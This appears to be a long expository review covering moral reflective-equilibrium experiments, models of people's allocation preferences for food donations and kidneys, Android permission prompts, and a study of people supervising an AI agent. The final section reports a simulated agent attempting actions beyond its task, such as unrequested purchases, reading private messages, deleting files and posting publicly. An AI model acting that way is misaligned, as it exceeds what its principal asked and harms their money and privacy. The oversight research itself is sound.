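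Under Goodman's formula, a person gives up either the rule or the judgment, depending on which they are more willing to lose. Lerner and Leslie (2013), in *Generics, Generalism, and Reflective Equilibrium*, find similar wording in Rawls. Critics such as Richard Brandt and Peter Singer object that a person could reach equilibrium merely by making their existing biases consistent. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes "wide" reflective equilibrium, a version of the method meant to meet this objection. This version also has people test their principles and judgments against background theories, such as findings from psychology, that have largely independent support.

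Researchers have only recently begun to study reflective equilibrium in the laboratory, as Gaitán, Aguiar and Viciana (2024) note in *The Experimental Turn in Moral and Political Philosophy*. Their experiments mostly imitate narrow reflective equilibrium, with participants taking a few minutes to consider their own principles alongside their own verdicts on cases.

### One dilemma and a utilitarian principle

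In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) tested whether a single case could weaken people's belief that in life-or-death situations one should always "take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". They used the Transplant dilemma, in which a person can save five dying patients by taking the organs of someone who would otherwise live. Most people accept the principle, but an overwhelming majority reject the transplant.

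Online participants judged six short stories. One group finished with the Transplant dilemma, while a control group never saw it. Everyone then used an unnumbered slider to rate their agreement with the principle, which appeared among other statements that helped hide the study's purpose. About six hours later they rated it again.

In the first experiment, 67 of the 195 participants came back for the second session. Those who had read the dilemma agreed with the principle less than the control group, by 0.79 standard deviations at first and 0.59 after the delay. The change therefore lasted at least six hours, but the study did not measure it beyond that day.

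People may simply have remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, so in a second experiment, which 117 people completed, some participants rated the principle only after the delay. If you randomly picked one of these participants who had read the dilemma and one who had not, the one who had not would give the higher rating about 67% of the time. If the dilemma had no effect, the figure would be 50%. Among people who had also rated the principle immediately, it was 82% at first and 80% after the delay. The effect therefore appeared even without an earlier rating to repeat, though it may have been weaker. The 67% estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 53 people.

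Nobody rated the principle before reading the stories, so the results cannot show how many people changed their minds. A few participants may have abandoned the principle, or many may have become slightly less sure of it.

Some participants may also have had an unstated exception from the start. Horne and colleagues acknowledge that people could have read "whatever means necessary" without thinking of killing an innocent person. Those participants would have lowered their rating without changing what they believed. The researchers think participants more likely did have killing in mind, since the principle mentions life and death. Asking people beforehand whether the principle permits killing would help settle this.

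### Choosing what to give up

In *Concrete Over Abstract*, Schoenegger and Grodeck (2022) let 543 online participants resolve conflicts between general principles and judgments about specific cases themselves. The conflicts came from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. For example, a person might agree that more total happiness is always better, yet prefer a small thriving population to a vast one whose lives are barely worth living. If the vast population has more total happiness, that preference contradicts the principle.

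When a participant's verdict conflicted with a principle they had endorsed, they could revoke the principle, change the verdict or leave the conflict unresolved. Participants were significantly more likely to revoke the principle than to change the verdict, although some preferred to stay consistent with their principles.

Andersson, Lambrecht and Miettinen found a similar pattern in *Personal and societal conflict of distributive principles and preferences*. Participants in a large online experiment chose between income distributions and said which principles of distribution they accepted, including the utilitarian principle and the Rawlsian principle, which favours the worst off. A random half of the participants could resolve any conflicts between their principles and their choices, and most who did so dropped the principle.

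The exception was the efficient transfer principle, which holds that moving money from a richer person to a poorer one is an improvement if none is lost in the transfer. After people had resolved their conflicts, it had significantly more support than the other principles, perhaps because it does not require anyone to accept a transfer that wastes money. At first, the principles had been about equally popular, apart from one based on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, so people's first endorsements did little to predict which principles they would keep.

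Neither experiment shows that people always trust a verdict more than a principle, because revoking the principle can be the easier way to restore consistency. If one principle conflicts with three verdicts, a person can drop the principle or revise all three verdicts. Someone equally attached to the principle and to each verdict might drop the principle just to make fewer changes.

Schoenegger and Grodeck's three options also did not include amending the principle, which is the most common move when philosophers use the method. A participant who thought that more happiness is better except when lives are barely worth living had to give up the whole principle, give up the verdict, or leave the conflict unresolved. Some participants who revoked a principle may have wanted only to add an exception.

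Population cases are also easy to misread. A commenter on *The psychology of population ethics*, an online discussion of another survey, points out that someone may call adding a happy life good because they are thinking of the parents, when the question is meant to concern only the person created. If their judgment conflicts with a principle, the conflict may disappear once they understand the case.

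### How the order of cases changes a principle

In these experiments, people changed a principle because it conflicted with their judgment of a case. People can also adopt a principle because it fits their judgments, which may depend partly on chance. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) compared professional philosophers with two other groups. Participants judged pairs of cases in different orders, including two trolley cases: turning the train onto one person (Switch) and pushing a man into its path (Push).

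People who saw Push first tended to condemn it and then judge Switch about as harshly. People who saw Switch first often accepted it but still condemned Push, so only about half of them rated the two cases the same. The philosophers' verdicts changed with the order as much as everyone else's.

At the end, participants said whether using one person's death as a means to save several others is morally better than, worse than or the same as causing it as a side effect. Participants who answered "worse" endorsed the principle of double effect, which would justify treating Push and Switch differently. Schwitzgebel gives the philosophers' answers in a post about the study, *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012). In the last two rows, a second pair of cases, about moral luck, also came in an order chosen to encourage either different or equal ratings.

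| Group | Endorsed double effect after an order that encourages different ratings | Endorsed it after an order that encourages equal ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, by order of Switch and Push | 62% | 46% |
| Philosophers, both pairs arranged | 70% | 28% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and expertise in ethics, both pairs arranged | 62% | 29% |

The 42-point gap in the second row implies that at least about 42% of the philosophers would have answered differently if they had seen the cases in the other order. By the time they answered, all of them had read the same cases, and most had presumably known the principle for years.

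Non-philosophers' answers about the principle did not depend on the order of the trolley cases. Schwitzgebel suspects that many of them did not connect the abstract question with the cases, which they had judged much earlier. Their stable answers may therefore not show a firmer commitment to the principle. Participants in Horne's experiments, who were not selected for philosophical training, did revise their principle after a case. But the conflict there was much more obvious, between a rule about saving the most lives by whatever means and a refusal to take someone's organs.

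Schwitzgebel concludes that philosophers often choose principles to rationalise verdicts they have already reached. Jeremy Pierce, a reader of the post, objected that some philosophers recommend finding a principle to fit one's verdicts. Doing so is also half of the method of reflective equilibrium. Schwitzgebel replied that a principle found this way may still be true, but that philosophers would not accept the order of the cases as a reason for endorsing it.

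The reply seems right, and it exposes a weakness in testing a principle by its agreement with verdicts about cases. Philosophers who see the cases in different orders can each end up with a principle that fits their own verdicts perfectly. The fit does not show which principle is better, because the order influenced the verdicts and each philosopher then chose a principle to match.

More ordinary reflection may not help. A later study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider variants of the case, but this did not reduce the effects of order or wording. Another reader of Schwitzgebel's post suggested telling philosophers about order effects and letting them reconsider, which would bring the experiment closer to wide reflective equilibrium.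 Schwitzgebel thought the information could weaken the effect, but might also strengthen it by making people try harder to be consistent.

### Judging paired cases again

People reduce inconsistencies when they get a second chance. *Fallible but improvable*, a 2026 conference paper, reports two exploratory studies with 148 and 451 participants and an experiment with 1,313. In the experiment, participants used a six-point scale to judge five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent. They rated the two cases differently in 62% of pairs.

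Everyone then judged the cases again. One group saw them on separate screens, as before. Another saw both cases in a pair on one screen. A third also saw them together, after looking at their own earlier ratings and saying whether these were consistent. The table shows the second-round results for the pairs that had received different ratings in the first round.

| Difference between the two ratings | Cases shown separately | Cases shown together | Shown together after a prompt |
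|---|---|---|---|
| Disappeared | 38% | 52% | 51% |
| Became smaller | 18% | 16% | 15% |
| Stayed the same | 37% | 25% | 29% |
| Became larger | 7% | 7% | 5% |

Random answering could produce some of this improvement. The table includes only pairs that started with a difference, and a large difference has more room to shrink than to grow. A better measure adds up the differences across all five pairs, including those that began with equal ratings. Among people who saw the cases separately, the average total fell from 5.11 points to 3.68. Random changes alone would have left it about the same, though participants may have answered more carefully the second time.

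The average participant's total fell by 38% when the cases were shown together, compared with 23% when they were on separate screens, a statistically significant difference. With the prompt it fell by 48%, but the further drop could have been due to chance (p = 0.069). Some people who openly recognised an inconsistency left it in place, while others removed one without acknowledging it.

These participants were reconciling two verdicts, not a verdict and a principle. The researchers also decided which cases were equivalent, so a participant who saw a relevant difference between them had no inconsistency to correct. Even when someone does remove an inconsistency, their judgments may not become more accurate, because they can change the better verdict to match the worse one.

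The trolley results show how this could happen. People who judge Push first and then condemn Switch equally give consistent ratings, but seeing Push first has influenced how they rate Switch. A score based only on differences between ratings would rank them as better judges than people who saw Switch first and rated the cases differently. Showing the cases together may still help people notice an accidental influence, but the experiment did not measure this.

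### Why exceptionless principles sound true

People may drop general principles so readily because they accepted them too easily. Lerner and Leslie base an explanation on generics, general statements without a word such as "all" or "some". The generic "Ducks lay eggs" is true even though male ducks do not lay eggs, whereas a single male duck makes the universal statement "All ducks lay eggs" false.

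Adults often accept a false universal statement when the matching generic, such as "Tigers have stripes", is true, a tendency called generic overgeneralisation. Lerner and Leslie describe experiments by Leslie, Khemlani and Glucksberg (2011) in which participants accepted statements such as "All tigers have stripes" 78% of the time. They accepted statements such as "All lions have manes" 51% of the time, although these are false of at least half the animals.

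Ignorance does not explain why people accept these false universal statements. In one experiment, participants judged the statements and also took a test that asked, for example, whether female lions have manes. When the test came second, on 40% of trials they accepted a universal statement and then correctly said that only one sex had the feature. When the test came first, on 19% of trials they still accepted a statement that their own test answer had contradicted. Participants also do not seem to have been thinking only of female ducks, because the effect persisted when they first read that there were 431 million ducks in the world.

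Lerner and Leslie's explanation is that people first check whether the generic is true. If it is, the universal sounds true as well, and they reject it only if they think of a counterexample, which takes time and effort. In a study by Meyer, Gelman and Stilwell (2010), people who had to answer quickly accepted more false statements such as "All dogs have four legs".

Moral principles could be generics, which are general statements that can be true despite exceptions. If it is fine to lie to a murderer about where the intended victim is hiding, then "Lying is always wrong" is false, but "Lying is wrong" could still be true. Someone who finds "Lying is always wrong" obvious may be responding to "Lying is wrong". Their confidence would then be poor evidence that lying is always wrong, because they would feel about as confident even if there were exceptions.

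Someone who leaves an exception unstated says "always" without quite meaning it, and so has not accepted anything false. In generic overgeneralisation, the person understands "always" but accepts a false sentence because they judge it by answering an easier question. Both people will back down from "always" when they consider the case of the murderer.

The account would explain why Horne's participants could endorse an "always" principle and then lose confidence in it after one case. They may have kept the generic belief that one should save more lives throughout. The account also fits Schoenegger and Grodeck's finding that support for utilitarian principles fell when the cases came first. But it cannot explain why the order of the trolley cases affected philosophers' views on double effect, since every philosopher had seen the same potential counterexamples.

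The evidence for moral overgeneralisation is indirect. Lerner and Leslie cite a study by Van Bavel and colleagues (2012), in which some people judged whether actions such as eating fast food or carrying a concealed knife would be morally good or bad, and others judged whether they would be good or bad in practical terms or for their pleasure. The moral judgments more closely matched participants' views on whether everyone should be required to do or avoid the action, without exception, than the other judgments did. This suggests that people generalise readily from moral judgments, but it is not evidence that they accept moral universals despite knowing exceptions. A direct test would be to ask the same people whether lying is always wrong and whether it is wrong to lie to the murderer, as in the animal experiments with lions and manes.

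### Whether the case should win

Lerner and Leslie argue that when a moral principle conflicts with people's verdict on a case, they should side with the verdict unless the principle both sounds plausible and has support from other cases, and there is an independent reason to distrust the verdict.

Lerner and Leslie's example is Singer's principle that we ought to prevent something bad whenever we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. It implies that someone who bought a luxury car should have bought a cheaper one and given the difference to an effective charity. Many such buyers would reject the principle because they feel they did nothing wrong. Lerner and Leslie think Singer cannot answer these buyers by saying that the principle is obvious. But the principle could still outweigh the buyers' verdict if it explains a wide range of other verdicts and if selfishness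 accounts for theirs.

The experiments on revision do not establish either condition. They show which belief people gave up, and people can give up the wrong one. For example, car buyers might all drop Singer's principle for the same selfish reason, in which case their agreement would add little evidence against it.

Horne and colleagues chose the Transplant dilemma because almost everyone rejects the transplant. Someone who judged only cases like Switch, where most people accept the sacrifice, would have little reason to doubt that one should always save the most lives. Whether people keep a principle therefore depends partly on which cases they consider and in what order.

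Lerner and Leslie cite the order effects as evidence that philosophers are prone to bias and so may overgeneralise like anyone else. But those effects distorted judgments about cases, which Lerner and Leslie favour by default. Their argument gives people a reason to distrust the feeling that a principle is obvious, but it does not show that every conflicting judgment about a case is reliable.

A verdict on a case is a weak reason to give up a principle if the person would have reached a different verdict after reading another case first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman report that the order of the cases affected verdicts on Switch more than verdicts on Push. A verdict on Switch is therefore a weaker reason to give up a principle that forbids turning the train than a verdict on Push is to give up one that permits pushing the man. A stable verdict can still be wrong, since prejudices can be stable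 too.

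## Allocating food donations and kidneys: stated weights and learned models

When several people or organisations need the same thing, a rule for choosing among them must give each consideration a weight. People can state these weights, or software can infer them from their choices in individual cases. Researchers compared the two methods at a food charity in Pittsburgh, and studies of kidney allocation have measured how stable such choices are.

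### Two models of each person

The charity 412 Food Rescue sends volunteers to collect surplus food from donors and deliver it to organisations that serve people in need. Its staff were unsure how to balance short trips against need when choosing a recipient. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) asked donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff to build models of their own views. The models would then vote on which organisation should get each donation, and a human dispatcher would make the final choice.

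Each participant first answered 40 to 50 randomly generated questions about which of two organisations should receive a donation. The organisations differed in travel time, local poverty rate, number of clients, weeks since the last donation and other factors. Software then trained a model on each participant's answers. In a second session, each participant wrote a scoring rule that gave points for each factor, tried it on three to five pairs and adjusted it. Thirteen participants later answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain their models.

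The scoring rules were therefore not purely stated rules, because their authors had already judged dozens of cases.

### Fitting weights to choices

The learned model is a weighted sum. In a simplified version with two factors, each organisation's score is

score = w × poverty rate − travel time,

with the poverty rate in percentage points and travel time in minutes. The weight w is the number of extra minutes of driving that the person would accept to reach an area one point poorer. Suppose the person judges three pairs in which one organisation is farther away but in a poorer area.

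| Extra travel time | Extra poverty | Person's choice | What the choice implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 20 points | Farther | w is above 1 |
| 30 minutes | 15 points | Nearer | w is below 2 |
| 24 minutes | 16 points | Farther | w is above 1.5 |

Any w between 1.5 and 2 fits all three choices. If a new pair differs by 20 minutes of driving and 8 points of poverty, the extra poverty is worth only 12 to 16 minutes, so the model picks the nearer organisation.

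If the person also chooses the nearer organisation when the other is 10 minutes farther and 10 points poorer, w must be below 1, so no weight fits all four choices. The model that Lee's team used allows for this by adding a random amount to each score, so that a person usually picks the organisation with the higher score but sometimes picks the other, especially when the scores are close. The software searches for the weights that make the whole set of choices most likely, and the fourth choice lowers its estimate of w.

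A weighted sum can't express every preference. Several participants favoured medium-sized organisations over both small and large ones, but in a weighted sum, increasing an organisation's size can't raise its score up to a point and then lower it. Lee and colleagues tried adding squared terms, which captured this pattern better. The models became slightly less accurate overall, probably because there were too few answers to estimate the extra weights.

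### Which model people chose

Fifteen people completed the study. Before the last session they judged 50 new pairs. A researcher then showed each participant graphs of their two models, without revealing which was which, and went through every pair on which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Ten people said the learned model represented their beliefs better, and five chose their own scoring rule.

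Lee and colleagues give agreement rates for 14 of the 15 participants. On average, the learned models matched 83% of the new answers and the scoring rules matched 78%. Guessing would match 50%. The learned model did better for ten people and worse for three, with one tie. With so few people, an average difference of five points could easily be due to chance. The comparison also favours the learned models, since many participants had retrained theirs after writing their rule.

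For many participants, the learned model reflected their latest thinking. Some also thought it weighed the factors with more nuance, or preferred its smooth changes in score to the steps in their own rules. Four of the five who kept their own rule thought that rule was better at weighing what mattered and leaving out what didn't. For example, a learned model might have given an organisation more credit the larger it was, when the participant saw no reason to.

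The fifth participant, from a recipient organisation, kept his rule even though it matched only 76% of his answers and the learned model matched 90%. The model's higher agreement rate didn't persuade him because he didn't trust his answers to the pairs and thought they were mistaken. He also thought policy should rest on principles rather than case-by-case decisions.

A staff member reached the opposite conclusion. Her scoring rule favoured poor areas. Comparing pairs made her think about daily operations, and her learned model gave more weight to travel time. She found the scoring rule appealing as an ideal but chose the learned model because travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. Lee and colleagues suggest that writing a scoring rule encourages abstract thinking, while comparing pairs brings real organisations and constraints to mind.

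Writing a rule also changed how some people judged later pairs. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, but while writing her rule she decided that size should not matter. She then used the later pairs to check whether she could stick to that. She was therefore partly applying her rule when she answered, which would raise the agreement between her rule and her answers. Lee and colleagues based this finding on what participants said and did not count how many answers changed.

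These 15 people all dealt with the same charity and were willing to give several hours of their time. Another eight stopped after the first session. Those who stayed may have cared more about the problem, or had clearer views on it, than most people who are asked to write such a rule.

### How well people know their own weights

The scoring rules did almost as well as the learned models, which suggests that people know roughly how they weigh different factors. Other experiments give mixed support. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, the average correlation between the weights people reported and the weights that best fitted their choices was 0.57 to 0.86, depending on the study. Between a third and a half of participants also correctly reported the whole method they had used to choose, two to three times as many as guessing would produce.

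Parents choosing schools seemed to know their own priorities less well. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, the correlation between fitted weights and parents' ratings of importance averaged only 0.39. But using parents' stated weights instead of the fitted ones would have changed the choice in only 16% of 2,828 tasks. Stated weights can be inaccurate and still select the right school in most cases, because one school may be better on most counts.

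### What a weighted sum leaves out

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the United States about who should receive a kidney when two patients need it. Many felt that assigning weights to the patients' features best described how they decided. They could say which features mattered more, but could not give precise weights.

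Their reasoning often departed from a weighted sum. One person looked first at the years of life each patient would gain, and considered dependents only if those were close. Another thought a two-year difference in time on the waiting list was too small to matter. Two people counted dependents only if the dependents or the patient were young.

Some participants cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Suppose such a person thinks that having one or more dependents is worth six extra years of life to the patient. If one patient has four dependents and another has one but would live three years longer, this person would choose the patient who would live longer. A model that credits two years for each dependent would choose the patient with four. A model that uses a fixed credit per dependent cannot reproduce this person's view, however many choices it learns from.

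Four of the 20 changed their mind about whether a feature was relevant. One had said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant should not matter. But when comparing two patients, this person began to treat those hours as a sign of quality of life, a consideration missing from their general statement.

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) builds shortcuts like these into learned models and reports high accuracy on kidney choices. Such models may describe a person's reasoning better, but they are still trained on answers the person might not give again.

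### How steady the judgments are

Boerstler and colleagues asked people to judge the same pairs of kidney patients more than once, which Lee and colleagues did not do with their own pairs. In the larger of their two experiments, 52 people chose which patient should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their details rearranged. People gave their own more frequent answer at least 99% of the time on the three easy pairs and 86% to 88% of the time on the three hard ones. Only five people answered all six pairs the same way every time.

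These percentages are noise ceilings, so even a perfect rule would match only about 86% of verdicts on the least stable pair. Retest consistency on that pair was lower, roughly 80%, judging by the average and how much people varied. Even the 86% is slightly too high, because someone who tossed a coin 20 times would get their more frequent result 59% of the time on average.

Carelessness probably explains little of this inconsistency. After each choice, a window showed which patient was about to receive the kidney and let participants go back. They did so less than 2% of the time on the repeated pairs. On the hard pairs, they also took longer when their answer differed from their usual one.

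Verdicts on moral dilemmas are similarly unsteady. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people, twice, about a week apart, whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five. Between 8% and 20% of verdicts on each of the six dilemmas switched between "should" and "should not", with an average of 14%. About 11% more moved to or from the neutral midpoint. If only full reversals count as disagreement, retest consistency is 86%, which implies a noise ceiling of about 92%. The reversals averaged 3.6 points on a seven-point scale, so they were not just small movements around the midpoint.

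Most of these changes do not look like reasoned changes of mind. People who changed a verdict in the second round were more likely to change it again in the third. Only about a fifth of the changed verdicts came from people who said that thought or discussion had changed their mind.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the kidney test with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. People departed from their usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. As in the earlier experiment, they were less consistent when they found the choice difficult.

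### How inconsistency affects rules and learned models

Part of any measured gap between a rule and a person's case judgments therefore comes from noise in the judgments. Suppose the food charity's participants gave the answer they preferred 90% of the time. A scoring rule that matched 78% of their answers would have given the preferred result in about 85% of cases (0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.78), so the gap would shrink from 22 points to 15. With the same noise, the accuracy of the final location-sharing rules in Sadeh's laboratory study would rise from 70% to 75%. Most of both gaps would remain, but noise matters more in studies that use only hard cases.

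Another problem with learned models is that they are trained on inconsistent answers. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Predictions from two models of the same person matched on only 80% of pairs on average, compared with 73% for models of two different people. As a baseline, the researchers trained models on answers from a simulated person who followed a fixed list of priorities without error, and those models' predictions matched on 89% of pairs.

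About 11 of the 20 points of disagreement could therefore come from having only about 60 answers to learn from in each session. The other nine probably come from the participants, though their real preferences may also be harder to learn than a fixed list. Boerstler and colleagues take those nine points as evidence that people changed how they decided. But the simulated person made no mistakes, so random errors in real answers could also have caused them.

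With enough answers, random errors partly cancel out, and a learned model can be more consistent than the person it represents. But people are most likely to reverse the choices that are most useful for estimating their weights. In the two-factor example, the software learns about w mainly from pairs that force a trade-off between distance and poverty. When the nearer organisation is also in the poorer area, the choice is easy but provides almost no information about w.

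Inconsistent answers can also produce a misleading model. If the volunteer who wavered about size had favoured large and small organisations equally often, the software would have given size a weight near zero, as it would for someone who did not care about size.

One volunteer's learned model matched only 56% of the volunteer's answers on new pairs, possibly because the training answers were inconsistent. The volunteer's own scoring rule matched 80% of the same new answers, so noise in them cannot be the main cause, and the problem must lie in the model or its training answers. Lee and colleagues observed that learned models tended to be inaccurate when participants said they had applied their rules inconsistently.

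In the study of 404 people, one kind of learned model made errors about 16 percentage points more often for the least steady group than for the steadiest. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because the answers used to test the models were inconsistent too. But in three of four tests, errors for the least steady group also grew with time after training. Constant noise would not cause such an increase, so these people had probably changed how they decided.

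The steadier participants also changed, relying on fewer features in later sessions. They may have grown tired, which would make their early answers the better guide to their views, or practice may have helped them work out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which explanation is right from choices alone and also need to ask people for their reasons.

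## Permission rules for phone apps and AI agents

The food charity's software learned from dozens of choices before it modelled anyone's views. Phones have relied on a single answer. When an app first tries to read someone's location, the phone asks whether to allow it, then applies the answer to the app's later requests. AI agents need permission rules too, and more is at stake because they can spend money, send messages and delete files. But when Yan let people write such rules in advance, people mostly used the rules to postpone the decision.

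### One answer as a rule

Android, Google's phone operating system, adopted this "ask on first use" design in version 6.0. Earlier versions made people accept all of an app's permissions when they installed it. The newer design gives people more context, because they know what they were doing when the request appeared. But it also turns a judgment about one case into a general rule, which they may never have wanted. Someone who lets a weather app read their location while they check the forecast has also let it do so overnight or for advertising.

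In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) gave 36 people modified phones for a week. The phones sometimes took a screenshot when an app used a sensitive permission, such as access to location or text messages. Participants later viewed the screenshots and said whether they would have blocked each request. They would have blocked 35% of 423 requests. The figure was 29% when they could tell that the app was running and 43% when they could not. The most common reason was that the app did not seem to need the data. For example, one participant could not see why an alarm clock needed their location.

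An answer someone gives while using an app may therefore be wrong for requests the app makes in the background. Asking every time would be impractical, since apps used these permissions an average of 213 times an hour on each phone.

In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues then measured how well a person's first answer works as a rule. In early 2016, 131 people used modified phones for an average of 32 days. About once a day, the phone asked whether they would have allowed a request that an app had just made. The researchers compared each person's first answer for a given app and permission with their later answers for the same pair. For the median participant, the first answer matched 84.6% of the later ones.

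The first answer was only about ten percentage points more accurate than refusing every request would have been. Granting every request, as older versions of Android did, would have matched only 25% of the median participant's answers, so refusing every request would have matched 75%. Participants' answers also did not affect what the apps could do, and people might refuse less often if refusing stopped their apps from working.

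People also varied widely around the median. About half of the participants refused either more than 90% of requests or fewer than 10%. Their first answer matched 93% of later ones, which is unsurprising since they gave the same answer almost every time. For the other half, whose answers were more mixed, the first answer matched only 64.5%.

The 2017 paper cites the 2015 study as showing that first-use answers fail people more than half the time. The choice of requests may partly explain the difference. In 2015 the researchers picked screenshots to cover a wide range of apps and permissions, while in 2017 they favoured the requests that apps made most often. A rule is likely to look better on routine cases, as it did in the PeopleFinder field trials.

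### Changing circumstances or inconsistent answers

People can depart from their first answer because the circumstances have changed or because they answer inconsistently. Circumstances clearly had some influence, since participants with mixed answers refused at different rates depending on whether the app was visible.

Yet a more specific rule did not help. If the phone had asked about each app once when the app was visible and again when it was not, the first answers would have matched 83.3% of later ones, slightly less than before, and each person would have faced three or four more prompts.

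Inconsistent answers could explain this result. A rule based on one answer contains all the noise in that answer, however finely the cases are divided. If someone's answers matched a fixed preference 77% of the time, a later answer would agree with the first about 65% of the time (0.77² + 0.23²), even with no change in circumstances. That is almost exactly the figure for participants with mixed answers. The researchers never asked about the same request twice, so their data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

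They also trained a model to predict people's answers from the type of permission, the time of day, whether the app was visible, which app was in use, and how often the person had refused similar requests. The model matched 92.2% of the median participant's answers and reduced the share of decisions that wrongly allowed a request from 10% to 4.2%. Another version learned from other people's answers plus the new user's first 12, and reached 96.8%.

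The higher figure mostly reflects people who are easy to predict. Just over half of the participants refused nearly everything or nearly nothing, so the median falls among them. For people with mixed answers, Wijesekera and colleagues report that the model made 43% fewer errors than the first-use rule, which implies an accuracy of about 80%. Some of that gain may come from averaging several noisy answers instead of relying on one.

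### Three ways to supervise an agent

An agent's actions vary more than an app's requests for location, so a person has more to decide. In Yan's experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent attempted 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the task, such as trying to buy a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had requested.

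One group of 34 people approved or refused each action. Another 44 relied on a language model, which let eight required actions run and passed the other ten actions, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant. The remaining 35 set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five required actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

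People who wrote rules blocked 40% of the overreach, while those who approved each action blocked 60% and those with a model's review blocked 54%. After adjustment for the action and its order, rule writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with a model's review, but this difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Most required actions went ahead in all three groups.

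Rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but they did not reliably save time over the short session, because people also had to write them. Rule writers spent an average of 129 seconds on permissions, compared with 142 seconds for people who approved each action.

Yan defined overreach by what the task required, so an agent could overreach without acting against a participant's wishes. Of the participants asked to approve each action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, and many of them probably thought the call was useful. A better test of whether the agent followed participants' wishes is to compare what it did with the preferences they had stated before the task. Yan expected rules to match these preferences more closely than the model's review would. Instead, they matched 3.3 points less often, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

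### How ask rules behave

An "ask" rule leaves the decision about each action it covers to the principal, the person the agent acts for. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" in all four categories.

An ask rule leaves each case to the person, so it cannot by itself cause a wrong allow or a wrong block. It also cannot conflict with a case judgment, so an agreement rate would give no information about it. How well it protects someone depends on the answers they give later. Ask rules referred 199 overreach actions to participants, who approved 133 of them. Rules set to "never" blocked another 31, and rules set to "allow" let 15 run. Participants had therefore approved, case by case, 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

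The table shows how often people approved each overreach action when the agent asked.

| Overreach action | Approved every action themselves | Had a model's review | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
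| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

These approvals account for the whole difference in protection. If rule writers had approved 40% of the overreaching actions returned to them, as the people who decided on every action did, about 80 of those actions would have gone ahead instead of 133. With the 15 that ran automatically, about 95 of the 245 overreaching actions would have gone ahead. The rule writers would then have blocked 61%, about the same share as the people who decided on every action.

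The last column is slightly misleading because it leaves out people who had chosen "never" or "allow" for the category. The strictest participants in a category may therefore have had no decisions left to make. But this cannot explain most of the gap, because rule writers still let 60% of overreach through when the automatic outcomes are included.

Yan did not ask why the rule writers approved so much, so any explanation is a guess. Seeing fewer prompts is unlikely to be the reason, since the group with a model's review saw about as many and approved much less. That group knew that the model returned uncertain cases to them, which may have made them wary. The rule writers may also have felt that they had already taken precautions. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so that feeling is a poor guide to how much overreach they stopped.

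### From examples to rules to approvals

Before the task, everyone judged two examples in each category, choosing whether the assistant should act automatically, ask first or never act. Comparing these answers with the rules people then wrote shows where many of the rules to ask first came from.

| Answers to the two examples | Number of pairs | Pairs that led to an ask rule |
|---|---|---|
| Different | 66 | 53 |
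| Both "ask" | 52 | 51 |
| Both "allow" or both "never" | 22 | 10 |

When the two answers differed, "ask" was often the only rule consistent with both. In the spending category, one example was a small fee for something the person had requested, and the other was an optional extra they had not requested. Someone might want the assistant to pay the fee but never buy the extra, which the four-category rule language could not express. A rule such as "pay for what I request and nothing else" would have. Coarse categories may therefore explain up to 53 of the 114 "ask" rules.

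They do not explain the rest. In 51 cases, people had wanted the assistant to ask in both examples, so they preferred an ask rule. In ten others, people had given the same definite answer both times but did not make it a rule. These people had judged only two examples and may have been thinking of other cases that needed a different answer.

The private information category shows a possible downside of that caution. Both of the agent's attempts to read private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without stopping anything the task required. Participants did not know this in advance, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask". Those 23 then approved 32 of the 46 attempts they were asked about.

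People also approved actions they had earlier ruled out. Under ask rules, 56 overreach actions went for approval to people who had answered "never" to a matching example. Participants approved 24 of these actions, and 17 of the 35 people approved at least one. These approvals did not break the rules, which required only that the person be asked.

These reversals may have occurred partly because the examples were more general than the actions. One example mentioned "an optional add-on or pass", whereas the agent later offered a $25 lounge pass. A person could oppose unrequested purchases in general but find this one reasonable, which would be a real gap between a general statement and a case judgment. They could also have wavered, or pressed "allow" to get through the day.

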